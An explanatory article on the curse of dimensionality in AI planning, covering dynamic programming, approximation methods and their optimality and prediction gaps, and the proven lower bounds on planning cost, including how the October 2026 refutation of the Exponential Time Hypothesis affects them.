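# The Curse of Dimensionality in AI Planning: How Far Planners Can Optimise and What Their Approximations Miss

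## Planning by recursion, and why the tables grow too large

In planning, the curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth in the number of situations a planner has to evaluate as more variables are used to describe each one. Planning here means choosing actions whose consequences play out over many steps, as when a robot arm reaches around an obstacle or a power company decides how much water to release this week. Dynamic programming, a general method dating from the 1950s, finds the best action in every situation by filling in a table with one entry per situation. If each variable can take a hundred values, three variables need a million entries and ten need 10^20. Planners for most problems of practical size therefore approximate. Their behaviour can then fall short of the best possible, and it can also differ from what their designers believe it to be.

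Richard Bellman, an American mathematician, developed dynamic programming at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute then working for the US Air Force, after a colleague suggested in the summer of 1949 that he look at decisions made in stages. Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* reprints passages from Bellman's autobiography in which he recalls being struck that the solution was "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do; a policy", rather than the numbers or functions of time he was used to. In the opening pages of his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*, he used the phrase "the curse of dimensionality" for the computing burden that made larger problems impractical. Statisticians later used it for a related problem, the sparsity of data in high-dimensional spaces, but in planning it keeps Bellman's meaning.

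### States, actions and the Bellman equation

The standard model of a planning problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the planner observes the state s, which is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, and picks an action a. The planner receives a reward R(s, a), and the process moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by g^t, where the discount factor g is between 0 and 1. At g = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 percent of its full value.

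Under the Markov assumption, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a planner can ignore the past without losing anything (Büyüktahtakın, 2026, *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*). This holds only if the state is complete. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose model records only its position. Two robots can pass through the same point at different speeds and have quite different futures, so the state must also include velocity, and possibly battery charge or motor temperature. Each added variable makes the model more accurate but also makes the table larger.

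A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value function gives the total discounted reward to expect from each state by following it. The optimal value function V, the one belonging to the best policy, satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + g × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the highest total, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Once V is known, the best policy is to take the action that attains this maximum in each state. V is difficult to find because it appears on both sides of the equation.

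### A problem small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a workshop has two weeks left on the lease of one machine, which is either good or worn. Each week the manager either runs the machine or services it. Running a good machine earns 10 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. Servicing the machine earns nothing but makes it good for the following week. Two weeks is short enough to set g = 1.

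Backward recursion solves the last week first, since there are no later weeks to consider, and then uses that solution to work out the week before.

| Week | State | Value of running | Value of servicing | Best action and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Good | 10 | 0 | Run, 10 |
| 2 | Worn | 4 | 0 | Run, 4 |
| 1 | Good | 10 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 17 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Run, 17 |
| 1 | Worn | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Service, 10 |

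A worn machine in week 1 should go in for service, even though running it would earn more that week. In week 2 the same machine should run.

Forward recursion starts from the machine's current state and considers only the states that can follow. If the machine is worn now, there are four possible plans. Running twice earns 8, running then servicing earns 4, servicing then running earns 10, and servicing twice earns 0. The best action now is again to service, worth 10. The calculation leaves out what to do with a good machine in week 1, which isn't needed because the machine is worn.

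Backward recursion needs less computation than forward recursion when the horizon is long. It evaluates every action in every state at every stage, which here is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 evaluations. Forward recursion with b actions and H steps expands b^H action sequences, here 2^2 = 4. If the lease lasted ten weeks, backward recursion would need 40 evaluations, while forward recursion would expand 1,024 sequences, and more once it branched on whether the machine wears out.

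The tables grow too large when a problem has many variables. If the workshop has thirty machines, each good or worn, there are 2^30 states, more than a billion. If the manager can run or service each machine separately, there are also 2^30 joint decisions, and a week of running thirty good machines can end in any of 2^30 ways. Warren Powell, in *Value function approximations (VFAs)*, calls these the three curses of dimensionality. The state, the decision and the incoming random information can each be a long vector, and in his experience of industrial problems they usually are.

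### How fast the table grows

For continuous quantities such as angles and speeds, the planner must first divide each variable's range into a grid. With M grid points per variable and n variables, the table has M^n entries. Lee calculates that with 101 points per variable, two variables give 10,201 states, four give more than 10^8, and six give more than 10^12. At eight bytes per number, the six-variable table takes several terabytes, and a problem with a deadline needs a separate table for each time step.

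Six variables isn't many. A robot arm has at least two per joint, a position and a velocity, so an arm with seven joints has at least fourteen, and the same grid would have more than 10^28 points. Using 51 points per variable instead of 101 shrinks the six-variable grid about sixtyfold, to about 17.6 billion states, but adding a seventh variable multiplies that number by 51, which nearly cancels the saving.

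Computing time grows along with storage. The basic algorithm takes time proportional to the number of time steps, times the number of states, times the number of actions it tries in each state. With six state variables, three controls with 11 settings each and 100 time steps, it needs about 1.4 × 10^17 evaluations, which would take four and a half years on a machine doing a billion per second.

Forward search avoids exponential growth in the number of variables, but the number of sequences it must search grows exponentially with the length of the horizon. With b actions and a horizon of H steps, there are b^H action sequences, whether the problem has six variables or six hundred. At a discount factor of g = 0.99, rewards a hundred steps away still carry about a third of their weight, and a planner looking that far ahead with only two actions would face 2^100 sequences, about 10^30. If each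 action can have k different outcomes, the count rises to (bk)^H.

Some problems avoid both kinds of growth. In a case that control engineers use constantly, the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, which makes the value function quadratic at every stage. Backward recursion then only has to update a matrix, which for six variables means 36 numbers instead of a trillion. Formal lower bounds on the computation that planning requires address what happens without such structure. Rawat (2026) recounts in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists long coped by choosing small problems or finding ways to shrink large ones. That worked for many classical models, but a growing number of models are now hard to handle this way.

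### What planners do instead

Approximate dynamic programming is the general name for methods that give up the exact table. Most working systems combine several of them.

An early idea was to compute values at a selection of states, fit a function with adjustable coefficients to them, and use the function everywhere else. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, described this as trading computing time, "which is expensive, for additional memory capacity, which does not exist". Today the function is usually a neural network. Its errors are hardest to notice in states far from those used to fit it.

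In policy search, the designer picks a family of rules with adjustable parameters, tries them in simulation and keeps the parameters that score best, without computing values. Bellman (1953), in *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, already had a version called approximation in strategy space. Bertsekas (2017), in *A Series of Lectures on Approximate Dynamic Programming*, cites speed as an advantage, because after training the system only has to evaluate the rule. However, the best rule in the family may be much worse than the best possible rule.

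Limited lookahead is forward recursion that stops early. The planner searches a few steps ahead, assigns an estimated value to each state where the search stops, acts, and searches again from the state it reaches. Robots often plan this way. Anything beyond the cut-off affects the decision only through the estimates.

With sampling, the planner draws some states and outcomes at random instead of going through all of them, as the exact method does. In the basic scheme that Powell describes, the planner visits a state, samples what happens next, adds the reward to the current estimate for the next state to form a new estimate, and moves the stored value part of the way toward this estimate. Much of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by trial and error, builds on this step. Rawat warns that such methods can settle on an inferior policy without any diagnostic sign that they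 have. In the survey's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally matched or beat the sampling methods on problems small enough to allow both.

A planner can also simplify the problem and solve the simpler version exactly. It might replace each uncertain quantity with a single forecast, which engineers call certainty equivalence, or route a fleet one vehicle at a time while holding the other vehicles to a provisional plan. Bertsekas discusses both methods. An exact solution to the simplified problem may still work poorly in the real one.

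Finally, a planner can shrink the table. It can merge similar states and store one value for each group, or compute the full table once and then train a compact function to reproduce it. Merged states share a value even where the right actions differ, and a compact function can get individual entries wrong.

Powell reports a consensus after 2010 that approximating Bellman's equation is "a powerful strategy that works on a small number of specialized problems". He is writing about operations such as freight and inventory, and adds that published successes come from authors who chose their own test problems. Yet his best results, at a major railroad and across the truckload trucking industry, were on problems with very many variables. Those problems suited approximation because extra trucks in one place bring diminishing returns, which simple functions capture well. The number of variables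 alone is a poor guide to how badly an approximation will do.

### Three gaps

When a planner approximates, the policy it is assumed to follow can differ from the one it executes. The assumed policy is the one that designers or users believe the system follows, or that the planner's own value estimates are based on. The executed policy is the one the system actually follows. For example, a workshop's manual might describe a controller that services worn machines whenever enough time remains to benefit, while the real controller looks only one week ahead and so always runs them. The assumed policy is then the one in the manual, and the executed policy is to keep running worn machines.

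The optimality gap is the value of the best policy minus the value of the executed policy. Starting with a worn machine, the best policy earns 10 and the one-week controller earns 8, so the controller's optimality gap is 2.

The prediction gap is the value a planner predicts for its plan minus the value it obtains. Either this gap or the optimality gap can exist without the other. If the one-week controller forecast its earnings by simulating its own behaviour, it would correctly predict 8 and have no prediction gap. A second controller looks two weeks ahead, but in its model, which leaves out wear, a good machine stays good. It runs good machines and services worn ones in week 1, which is the optimal policy. But starting with a good machine, it predicts 20 and earns 17 on average. Its prediction gap is 3 and its optimality gap is zero, so judging the two controllers by forecast accuracy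 would favour the worse one.

A policy's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to optimal play, against an opponent who knows the policy and plays the best response. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimal policy plays each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against any opponent. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each also breaks even against random opponents, so a tournament against them would not reveal the weakness. An opponent who knows the policy plays paper every round, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter, so the policy's exploitability is a quarter of a stake per round.

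The prediction gap is the easiest of the three to measure, because it only requires running the system and comparing the result with the forecast. Measuring an optimality gap requires the value of the best policy, which the curse of dimensionality usually makes infeasible to compute, so exact figures exist mainly for problems that have been solved exactly. Measuring exploitability requires finding a best response, which is itself a planning problem. Even without one, the margin by which any opponent reliably beats a policy gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

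### How much a small error can cost

Suppose a planner has value estimates that are wrong by at most e in every state, and follows the greedy policy, meaning that in each state it takes the action that looks best under those estimates. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that its optimality gap, from any starting state, is at most

2ge / (1 − g).

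To prove the bound, let L be the greedy policy's loss in the state where it loses the most. In that state, the greedy action's estimated value is at least as high as the best action's. If the greedy action is actually worse, the estimates must be too high for the states it leads to, too low for the states the best action leads to, or both, each by at most e. These errors concern the next step, so they are discounted by g, and the choice of action loses at most 2ge. From the next step on, the greedy policy loses at most L again, also discounted by g. So L ≤ 2ge + gL, and solving for L gives the bound. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same inequality for planners that replace the average over outcomes with a measure of risk.

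With g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.98, or 198 times the error in the estimates.

A loss this large can occur. Suppose a planner can leave a room, after which nothing more happens, or stay and incur a penalty of 0.0198 per step. Leaving carries no penalty, so both places have a true value of 0. If the planner's estimates are 0.01 too high for the room and 0.01 too low for outside, staying appears to be worth −0.0198 + 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0099, and leaving appears to be worth 0.99 × (−0.01) = −0.0099. A planner that breaks this tie by staying incurs the penalty forever, for a total discounted loss of 0.0198 / 0.01 = 1.98.

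Whether a loss of 1.98 is large depends on the range of total value. If rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, total value can reach 100, and a loss of 1.98 is about two percent. If total value runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 is one percent of the range, but no policy could lose more than 1, so the bound is uninformative. Bounds for long horizons tend to be uninformative in this way, because 1 − g is then small.

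Singh and Yee acknowledge other limits. Nobody can compute e without already knowing the optimal values. A planner can measure how far its estimates move when it applies the Bellman equation to them once more, and if they move by at most d, then e is at most d / (1 − g). Using this in the loss bound divides by 1 − g a second time. With g = 0.99, the bound is 1.98 if e is known to be 0.01, but 198 if only d is known to be 0.01. A policy can also fail completely and still have a small discounted loss. If the only reward is for reaching a distant goal and the discount is steep, a policy that never arrives scores almost the same as one that does. Finally, the bound takes the estimates as given, so it does not cover how errors build up when a planner re-estimates its values over many iterations, which experience with Tetris illustrates.

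### Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates

The greedy bound limits the optimality gap. Prediction gaps have a separate cause, which operates even when the estimates are right on average.

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good options, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest is biased upward because it is the one with the most favourable error. That error averages about 2.5, so the chosen option looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. The average is about 1.5 with ten options and 0.56 with two, so the overestimate grows as the planner compares more options. Since the options are equally good, the planner loses nothing by its choice, and the only effect is a prediction gap. When options differ in value, the planner may choose a worse one because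 its error is favourable, which creates an optimality gap too.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a major reason why learning systems with fitted values were failing. They studied Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and updates it using the highest estimate in the next state. If the errors are spread evenly between −e and +e and all n actions are equally good, each update overstates the value by ge(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, where g is the discount factor. For five actions this is two thirds of ge. The bias shrinks when one action is clearly better than the rest, so they expected it to be mild in games, where good moves are few, and severe in navigation, where several directions are often about equally good.

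The bias matters because it can be larger than the differences in value that a planner relies on. Each step towards a distant goal should look more valuable than the one before, but discounting makes these increases tiny. Once the bias is larger than the increase, the planner ranks the steps in the wrong order. Thrun and Schwartz analysed an unfavourable case with five actions and a path of 60 steps, in which learning is expected to fail unless the errors stay below 0.0094, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 1.

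They then tried it on a simulated robot that had five possible movements and had to steer around an obstacle to a goal. Learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above, even with the best of the function-fitting methods they tested. In one of the weaker variants, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no state in the task could be worth more than 1.

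## What has been proved about the cost of near-optimal planning

If someone writes out a planning problem in full, with every state, reward and transition probability, finding the best policy is easy by the standards of complexity theory. The time it takes is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the written-out problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists deciding whether the value of such a problem reaches a given threshold as a task that linear programming can solve. But the written-out version can be enormous, as with the 2^30 states of the thirty-machine workshop. Researchers who study how much computation planning takes therefore ask how well a planner can do when it works from a short description or a simulator and cannot go through every state.

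The difficulty of planning can be measured by query complexity or computational complexity. Query complexity is the number of times a planner queries the model, where each query specifies a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. Computational complexity is the total number of operations, including those the planner performs on the answers. Each query takes at least one operation, so a lower bound on queries is also a lower bound on computing time. The converse does not hold, because a planner can have enough information to determine a good action but no fast way to compute it.

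Proofs of lower bounds on queries need no unproven assumptions, because a planner cannot use information it has not seen. But these bounds apply only to planners that treat the model as a black box. A planner that can read the model's equations may need fewer queries, as it does when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. Lower bounds on computing time can also cover planners that read the equations, but nearly all of them depend on unproven hypotheses about other problems. In October 2026, AI systems refuted one of these hypotheses.

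### Continuous problems

The size of a grid does not settle whether planning is expensive, because a cleverer method might not need the grid. For continuous problems in general, no such method exists. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount the result that Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989. Take a problem with n continuous state variables and m continuous decision variables, and ask for the optimal value function to within an error e. With the discount factor held fixed, the number of operations needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as

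(1/e)^(2n + m).

The state variables count twice in the exponent because the transition probabilities are a function of the current state, the decision and the next state. If smoothness is that function's only known property, a planner has to sample it everywhere. With six state variables and three controls, the exponent is 15, so halving the permitted error multiplies the minimum work by 2^15, or about 33,000.

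That bound applies to deterministic algorithms. In 1997 Rust showed that randomness helps when the planner chooses among finitely many actions. His method draws N states at random and computes values only for those. It estimates the value of what follows an action by averaging the values of the N states, weighting each by how likely the action is to lead there. The error of a random average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N regardless of the number of variables, so quadrupling N halves the error. The method does not extend to continuous decisions, because each step then requires a search for the best point in a continuous space, and Rawat and Rust note that this search takes a lot of computation even with randomness.

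Rust's guarantee also assumes that the transition probabilities do not vary too sharply, and the limit on sharpness stays the same however many variables there are. Bray objected in 2022 that this condition becomes very restrictive in high dimensions, because nearly all the state variables must behave almost like independent uniform noise. Suppose, for example, that each of thirty variables will next lie in one half of its range, and that the action determines which half. Only one random state in 2^30 is then a possible next state, so a sample of ordinary size will contain none. Rust himself, writing with Rawat, describes the method's general applicability as still debated.

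### Sparse sampling

In 2002, Kearns, Mansour and Ng published sparse sampling, a form of forward recursion whose running time does not depend on the number of states.

From the current state, the planner calls the simulator C times for each of the A available actions, which gives A × C possible next states. It does the same from each of those states, and continues to a depth of H steps. It then works backwards, starting by giving the states at depth H a value of 0. In each earlier state, it estimates the value of an action as its average reward plus the discounted average value of the C next states it sampled, and it gives the state the highest of these estimates. It then takes the action with the highest estimate in the current state and repeats the process from the state it reaches.

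In the workshop with one good machine and two weeks left, a planner with C = 4 simulates running the machine four times. Suppose three of the runs leave it good and one leaves it worn. Sampling the last week in the same way, the planner finds that a good machine is worth 10 and a worn one 4. Its estimate for running is 10 + (3 × 10 + 4)/4 = 18.5, above the true value of 17. Its estimate for servicing is 10, so it correctly runs the machine. The planner makes 8 simulator calls for the first week and 64 for the second.

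For one machine that is wasteful, since the full table needed only 8 evaluations. But suppose there are thirty machines and the manager can service at most one per week, which gives 31 actions. The table then has more than a billion states. With C = 10, planning two weeks ahead takes 310 + 310^2 = 96,410 calls, and three weeks takes about 30 million. Four weeks takes more than 9 billion, which is more than the number of states in the table.

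Kearns and colleagues also proved that a planner with only a black-box simulator needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the horizon. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) gives the bound as on the order of A^H queries, for A actions and a horizon of H steps, when the number of states has no limit. In a tree where every sequence of actions leads to a different state and only one of the A^H sequences ends in a reward, the planner can find the reward only by trying sequences until it happens on the right one. Discounting shortens the horizon, but at a factor of 0.99 it is still hundreds of steps.

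### When the value function is exactly linear

Sparse sampling does not use similarities between states. Designers often know a good deal about what makes a state valuable, and they express it as features, which are numbers computed from the state and action, such as how many machines are worn. Suppose the optimal value of every action in every state is exactly a weighted sum of d known features. The planner then has only d weights to find, however many states there are. Given the optimal values of d suitably different state-action pairs, it could find the weights by solving d linear equations.

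Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that any planner that works on every problem whose optimal action values are linear in d known features needs, in the worst case, a number of queries exponential in d or the horizon H, whichever is smaller. This is because simulators return rewards and next states, never optimal values. To observe the optimal value of an action, a planner would have to act optimally from there to the end, which is what it is trying to learn.

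The proof hides one good action among a huge number of alternatives. In d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. Every state in the construction offers one action for each of these nearly perpendicular directions. The proof uses one of the directions as the weights and keeps that choice secret from the planner. The action for that direction is then better than the others, which all have nearly the same value.

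Rewards are random and arrive only at the last step. The right action at that step is better by an exponentially small amount, which no planner can detect without exponentially many samples. This advantage grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start, so the first choice matters a great deal. The planner can either guess the secret direction from exponentially many candidates or try to measure the tiny difference at the last step. The argument depends on noise, because Wen and Van Roy had already described a planner in 2013 for problems with deterministic rewards and transitions that chooses a suboptimal action at most d times, over any number of attempts.

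One objection is that no real problem offers exponentially many actions. Weisz and others partly answered this in 2021 with TensorPlan, a planner that needs only polynomially many queries when the number of actions is fixed. Its query count is a polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where A is the number of actions and δ is the loss the user will accept. With d = H = 10 and δ = 0.1, that quantity is a million for two actions and 10^30 for ten. Weisz and colleagues then showed that planning again requires exponentially many queries once the number of actions reaches the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H. In their construction, the planner must find a secret corner of a high-dimensional cube. Each wrong guess reduces the reward still available, so the final reward is almost always zero and gives the planner almost no information.

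The number of queries needed also depends on where the optimal values are linear. If they are linear in every state, including states the process can never reach, and the planner has all the features in advance, then polynomially many queries are enough for any number of actions. Weisz and colleagues attribute this result to Du and others. If the values are linear only in the reachable states, the exponential bound proved by Weisz and colleagues applies. They point out that in robotics the set of reachable states often has a complicated shape, so features that fit everywhere would have to encode that shape, which looks difficult.

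Real features are never exact, and small errors can greatly weaken TensorPlan's guarantee. If the features are off by at most η and there are A actions, the loss it can guarantee with polynomially many queries is bounded by η^(1/A) times a polynomial in d and H. For η = 0.0001, η^(1/A) is 0.01 with two actions and 0.1 with four.

A neural network can represent some smooth value functions with few parameters, but Rawat and Rust caution that finding the best parameters may itself be subject to a curse of dimensionality.

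### From queries to computing time

TensorPlan needs few queries for two or three actions, but processing the answers takes a long time. Every algorithm known for this setting took time exponential in d or H, and Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) explained why nobody had found a faster one in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*. They considered problems with two actions, deterministic transitions, random rewards and optimal values that are exactly linear in d features. They proved that no randomised algorithm can reliably find a near-optimal policy for all such problems in polynomial time unless two complexity classes, NP and RP, are equal. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP contains those that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly with a small chance of wrongly answering "no". Almost all complexity theorists believe that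 the two classes differ.

The proof converts a logic problem called 3-SAT into a planning problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of many clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Each state in the planning problem is one assignment. The planner receives a clause that the current assignment violates, and each of its three actions flips one of the variables in that clause. Any solution must differ from the current assignment on at least one of these variables, so at least one of the flips moves the assignment closer to that solution. A small change to the construction reduces the three actions to two.

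Reaching the solution gives a large reward. A planner that runs out of steps gets a reward with such a small probability that, in polynomial time, it will almost certainly receive only zero rewards. The rewards therefore don't help it solve the puzzle, but any near-optimal policy it finds leads to the solution, so a fast planner could be used to solve the puzzle quickly.

"Not polynomial" leaves a wide range of possible running times. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) narrowed that range by redesigning the puzzle so that the final rewards carry almost no information until the planner has made exponentially many attempts. It showed that with three actions, the time needed is exponential in the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. The best known algorithms take time exponential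 in d or √H, so a gap remains. When there are very many features, the lower bound rises to about exp(√H), nearly matching the best known algorithms.

In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) asked whether it helps if the values are linear for a whole family of policies, not just the best one. They proved that finding a near-optimal member of a family of greedy policies is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. For softmax policies, which pick each action with a probability that rises with its score, they obtained a lower bound exponential in roughly the cube root of d.

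Both exponential bounds assume the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, is that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than 0. The randomised version extends this to algorithms that make random choices and occasionally give a wrong answer.

Exponential time bounds for some board games need no such assumption. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n × n board, with no fifty-move rule, is complete for exponential time. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under Japanese-style rules for repeated captures. Completeness means that these games are at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, some of which provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

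### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by its AI, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new 3-SAT algorithm as a polynomial factor times

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so no constant c can satisfy the hypothesis. Anthropic released a separate refutation, *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs. The algorithms are deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm is also a randomised one that never errs, so the randomised hypothesis also fails.

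| Lower bound on planning | Cost | Assumption | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous problems: (1/e)^(2n + m) | Operations | None | Stands |
| Black-box simulator: about A^H | Queries | None | Stands |
| Linear values, many actions: exponential | Queries | None | Stands |
| Linear values, two actions: more than polynomial | Time | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
| Linear values, three actions: exponential | Time | Randomised hypothesis | Lost its support |
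| Greedy policy family: more than polynomial | Time | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Softmax policy family: exponential | Time | Randomised hypothesis | Lost its support |
| Chess and Go on n × n boards: exponential | Time | None | Stands |

Some papers contain bounds of both kinds. Besides proving the result in the table, Kane and colleagues used the randomised hypothesis in 2022 to derive a lower bound of d^(log d / log log d). That lower bound no longer has support. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) considers a planner that must commit to K actions in advance. Its proof that this planning problem is NP-complete stands, but its claim that the time must grow exponentially with K relied on the original hypothesis.

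These bounds may still be true even though they have lost their support, and nobody has found a planner that beats them. Kane and colleagues' 2022 argument shows that a planner fast enough to beat their d^(log d / log log d) bound would give a 2^(O(n / log n))-time algorithm for 3-SAT puzzles with at most one solution. That is faster than the running time OpenAI proved.

The new algorithm does not speed up planners either. To use it, a planner would have to convert planning problems into puzzles without adding many variables, while the hardness proofs convert puzzles into planning problems. A formula describing a plan normally has a variable for each state variable at each step, so thirty machines over fifty weeks need 1,500 variables before counting the actions. The Computational Complexity post describes the same obstacle for the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still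 take roughly 2^n time. Even a modest increase in the number of variables cancels the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of requiring a solution to form a connected network. The natural encoding uses about n log n variables, and at that size the new bounds no longer yield subexponential time.

The saving is also tiny at realistic sizes. The published running time includes an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the new algorithm would take about 2^970,000 steps on a formula with a million variables. The best older algorithms take about 1.307^n steps for n variables, which is about 2^390,000 for the same formula. On these assumptions, the new algorithm would be faster only beyond about 2^560 variables.

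Theorists have begun to recover lower bounds from other hypotheses. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out only algorithms that reduce the exponent by a fixed power, for instance from L to L^0.99, where L is the length of the formula. OpenAI's algorithm saves less than that. Brunner and colleagues prove that many of the old bounds still hold with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, and they extend the method to randomised algorithms. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers other bounds from an assumption about how hard it is to find groups of mutually connected points in a network.

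Their examples are mostly problems about graphs and formulas. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published restated versions of the planning bounds. The calculation looks straightforward for Kane and colleagues' 2023 result. In their proof, d and H grow roughly as the fourth power of the number of variables in the puzzle, so the randomised Satisfiability Hypothesis should rule out planners whose running time is exponential in min(d, H)^(1/4 − ε), for every ε greater than 0. The details still need checking, because Brunner and colleagues' general theorem covers direct translations from one problem to another, while Kane and colleagues' proof simulates a planner interacting with its environment.

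*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that the refutations "underline the importance of unconditional lower bounds", but acknowledges that such bounds for general computers are far beyond current techniques. Unconditional query bounds can be proved only because they count how often an algorithm consults the model and ignore the rest of its computation.

### Structure that does make planning cheaper

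Two methods from 2026 show what kind of extra structure helps. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) addresses the exponential growth of computation with the horizon. Ordinary sparse sampling draws a separate set of next states for every action in every state, so the tree keeps branching. Graph Sparse Sampling instead draws one shared set of states for each future step and uses it to evaluate every action at the step before, weighting each sampled state by how likely that action is to lead to it. The weighting resembles Rust's, but the planner samples only around futures relevant to its current state.

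Planning with 1,000 shared states per step, two actions and a horizon of ten takes about 1,000 × 2 × 1,000 × 10 = 20 million weighted terms. Sparse sampling with ten samples per action would need about 10^13 simulator calls. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that, under certain conditions, the number of samples their planner needs grows only polynomially with the horizon. In three continuous-control benchmarks, the planner matched or beat tree-based planners, often in less time.

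The most important condition is overlap, meaning that states likely to follow an action must also be reasonably likely under the distribution that generated the shared sample. The tree with a single hidden reward has no overlap, because every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so samples cannot be shared. The planner also needs to calculate transition probabilities, which a black-box simulator does not provide. Without them, it can use a smoothed approximation, which introduces some bias. The method is therefore consistent with the A^H lower bound.

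*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) studies partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the planner receives only noisy observations of the state, as when a doctor infers a patient's condition from symptoms. The best action can then depend on the entire history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning in this setting is PSPACE-hard, which theorists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP.

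Dobson and colleagues call a problem decodable if a guess based on the latest observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state. For ρ = 0.5, the chance that fourteen guesses in a row are all wrong is less than one in ten thousand. The planner receives no feedback on which guesses were right, but given the time of the last correct one, it could compute everything relevant from the actions and observations since then. It therefore stores recent history and a probability distribution over that time, and runs dynamic programming on these summaries.

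The resulting time is quasipolynomial, growing roughly like K^(log K) for a problem of size K. With K = 1,000 and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10^30, compared with 10^301 for 2^K, but still far too large for practical use. With ten states, ten actions and ten observations, fourteen steps of history allow up to 10^42 summaries before counting the probabilities. A designer can compute the best ρ for a given sensor in polynomial time and so check whether the guarantee applies. Finding the corresponding constant for the condition used in earlier work is NP-hard.

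Golowich and others showed in 2022 that no planner could do substantially better than quasipolynomial time on such problems, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Dobson and colleagues cited this result in November 2026, but because it depends on that assumption, whether a polynomial-time method exists is again an open question.

### Worst cases and particular problems

All of these lower bounds concern the worst case over a family of problems, so any planner that stays below the bound fails on at least one problem in the family. The proofs construct that problem from secret directions or disguised logic puzzles, and nothing similar need occur in a warehouse or a power grid. Dobson and colleagues make the same point about NP-hard problems, many of which people solve efficiently in practice because real cases have more structure than the worst ones.

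The bounds on games also describe how computation time grows with board size. Chess has one board size, so the theorem about n × n boards sets no minimum on the time it takes to play perfectly on 64 squares. In principle, someone could compute a full table of best moves once and look up every move. Chess has too many positions for this to be feasible, but the theorem does not establish that.

If a planner acts near-optimally on a large problem with little computation, the lower bound implies that the problem has some helpful property beyond those the theorem assumes, such as overlapping futures or informative observations. A designer who does not know what that property is cannot be sure it will remain when the problem changes. For example, an inventory planner might do well for years because demand at different sites rarely moves together, and then fail in a season when it does.

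The absence of a guarantee is weak evidence that a method will fail. Rawat observes that proofs in reinforcement learning often arrive years after practitioners have shown that an algorithm works. Researchers therefore need to measure how far a particular planner falls short of optimal on a particular problem, and they can do this most exactly in games small enough for a computer to solve completely.

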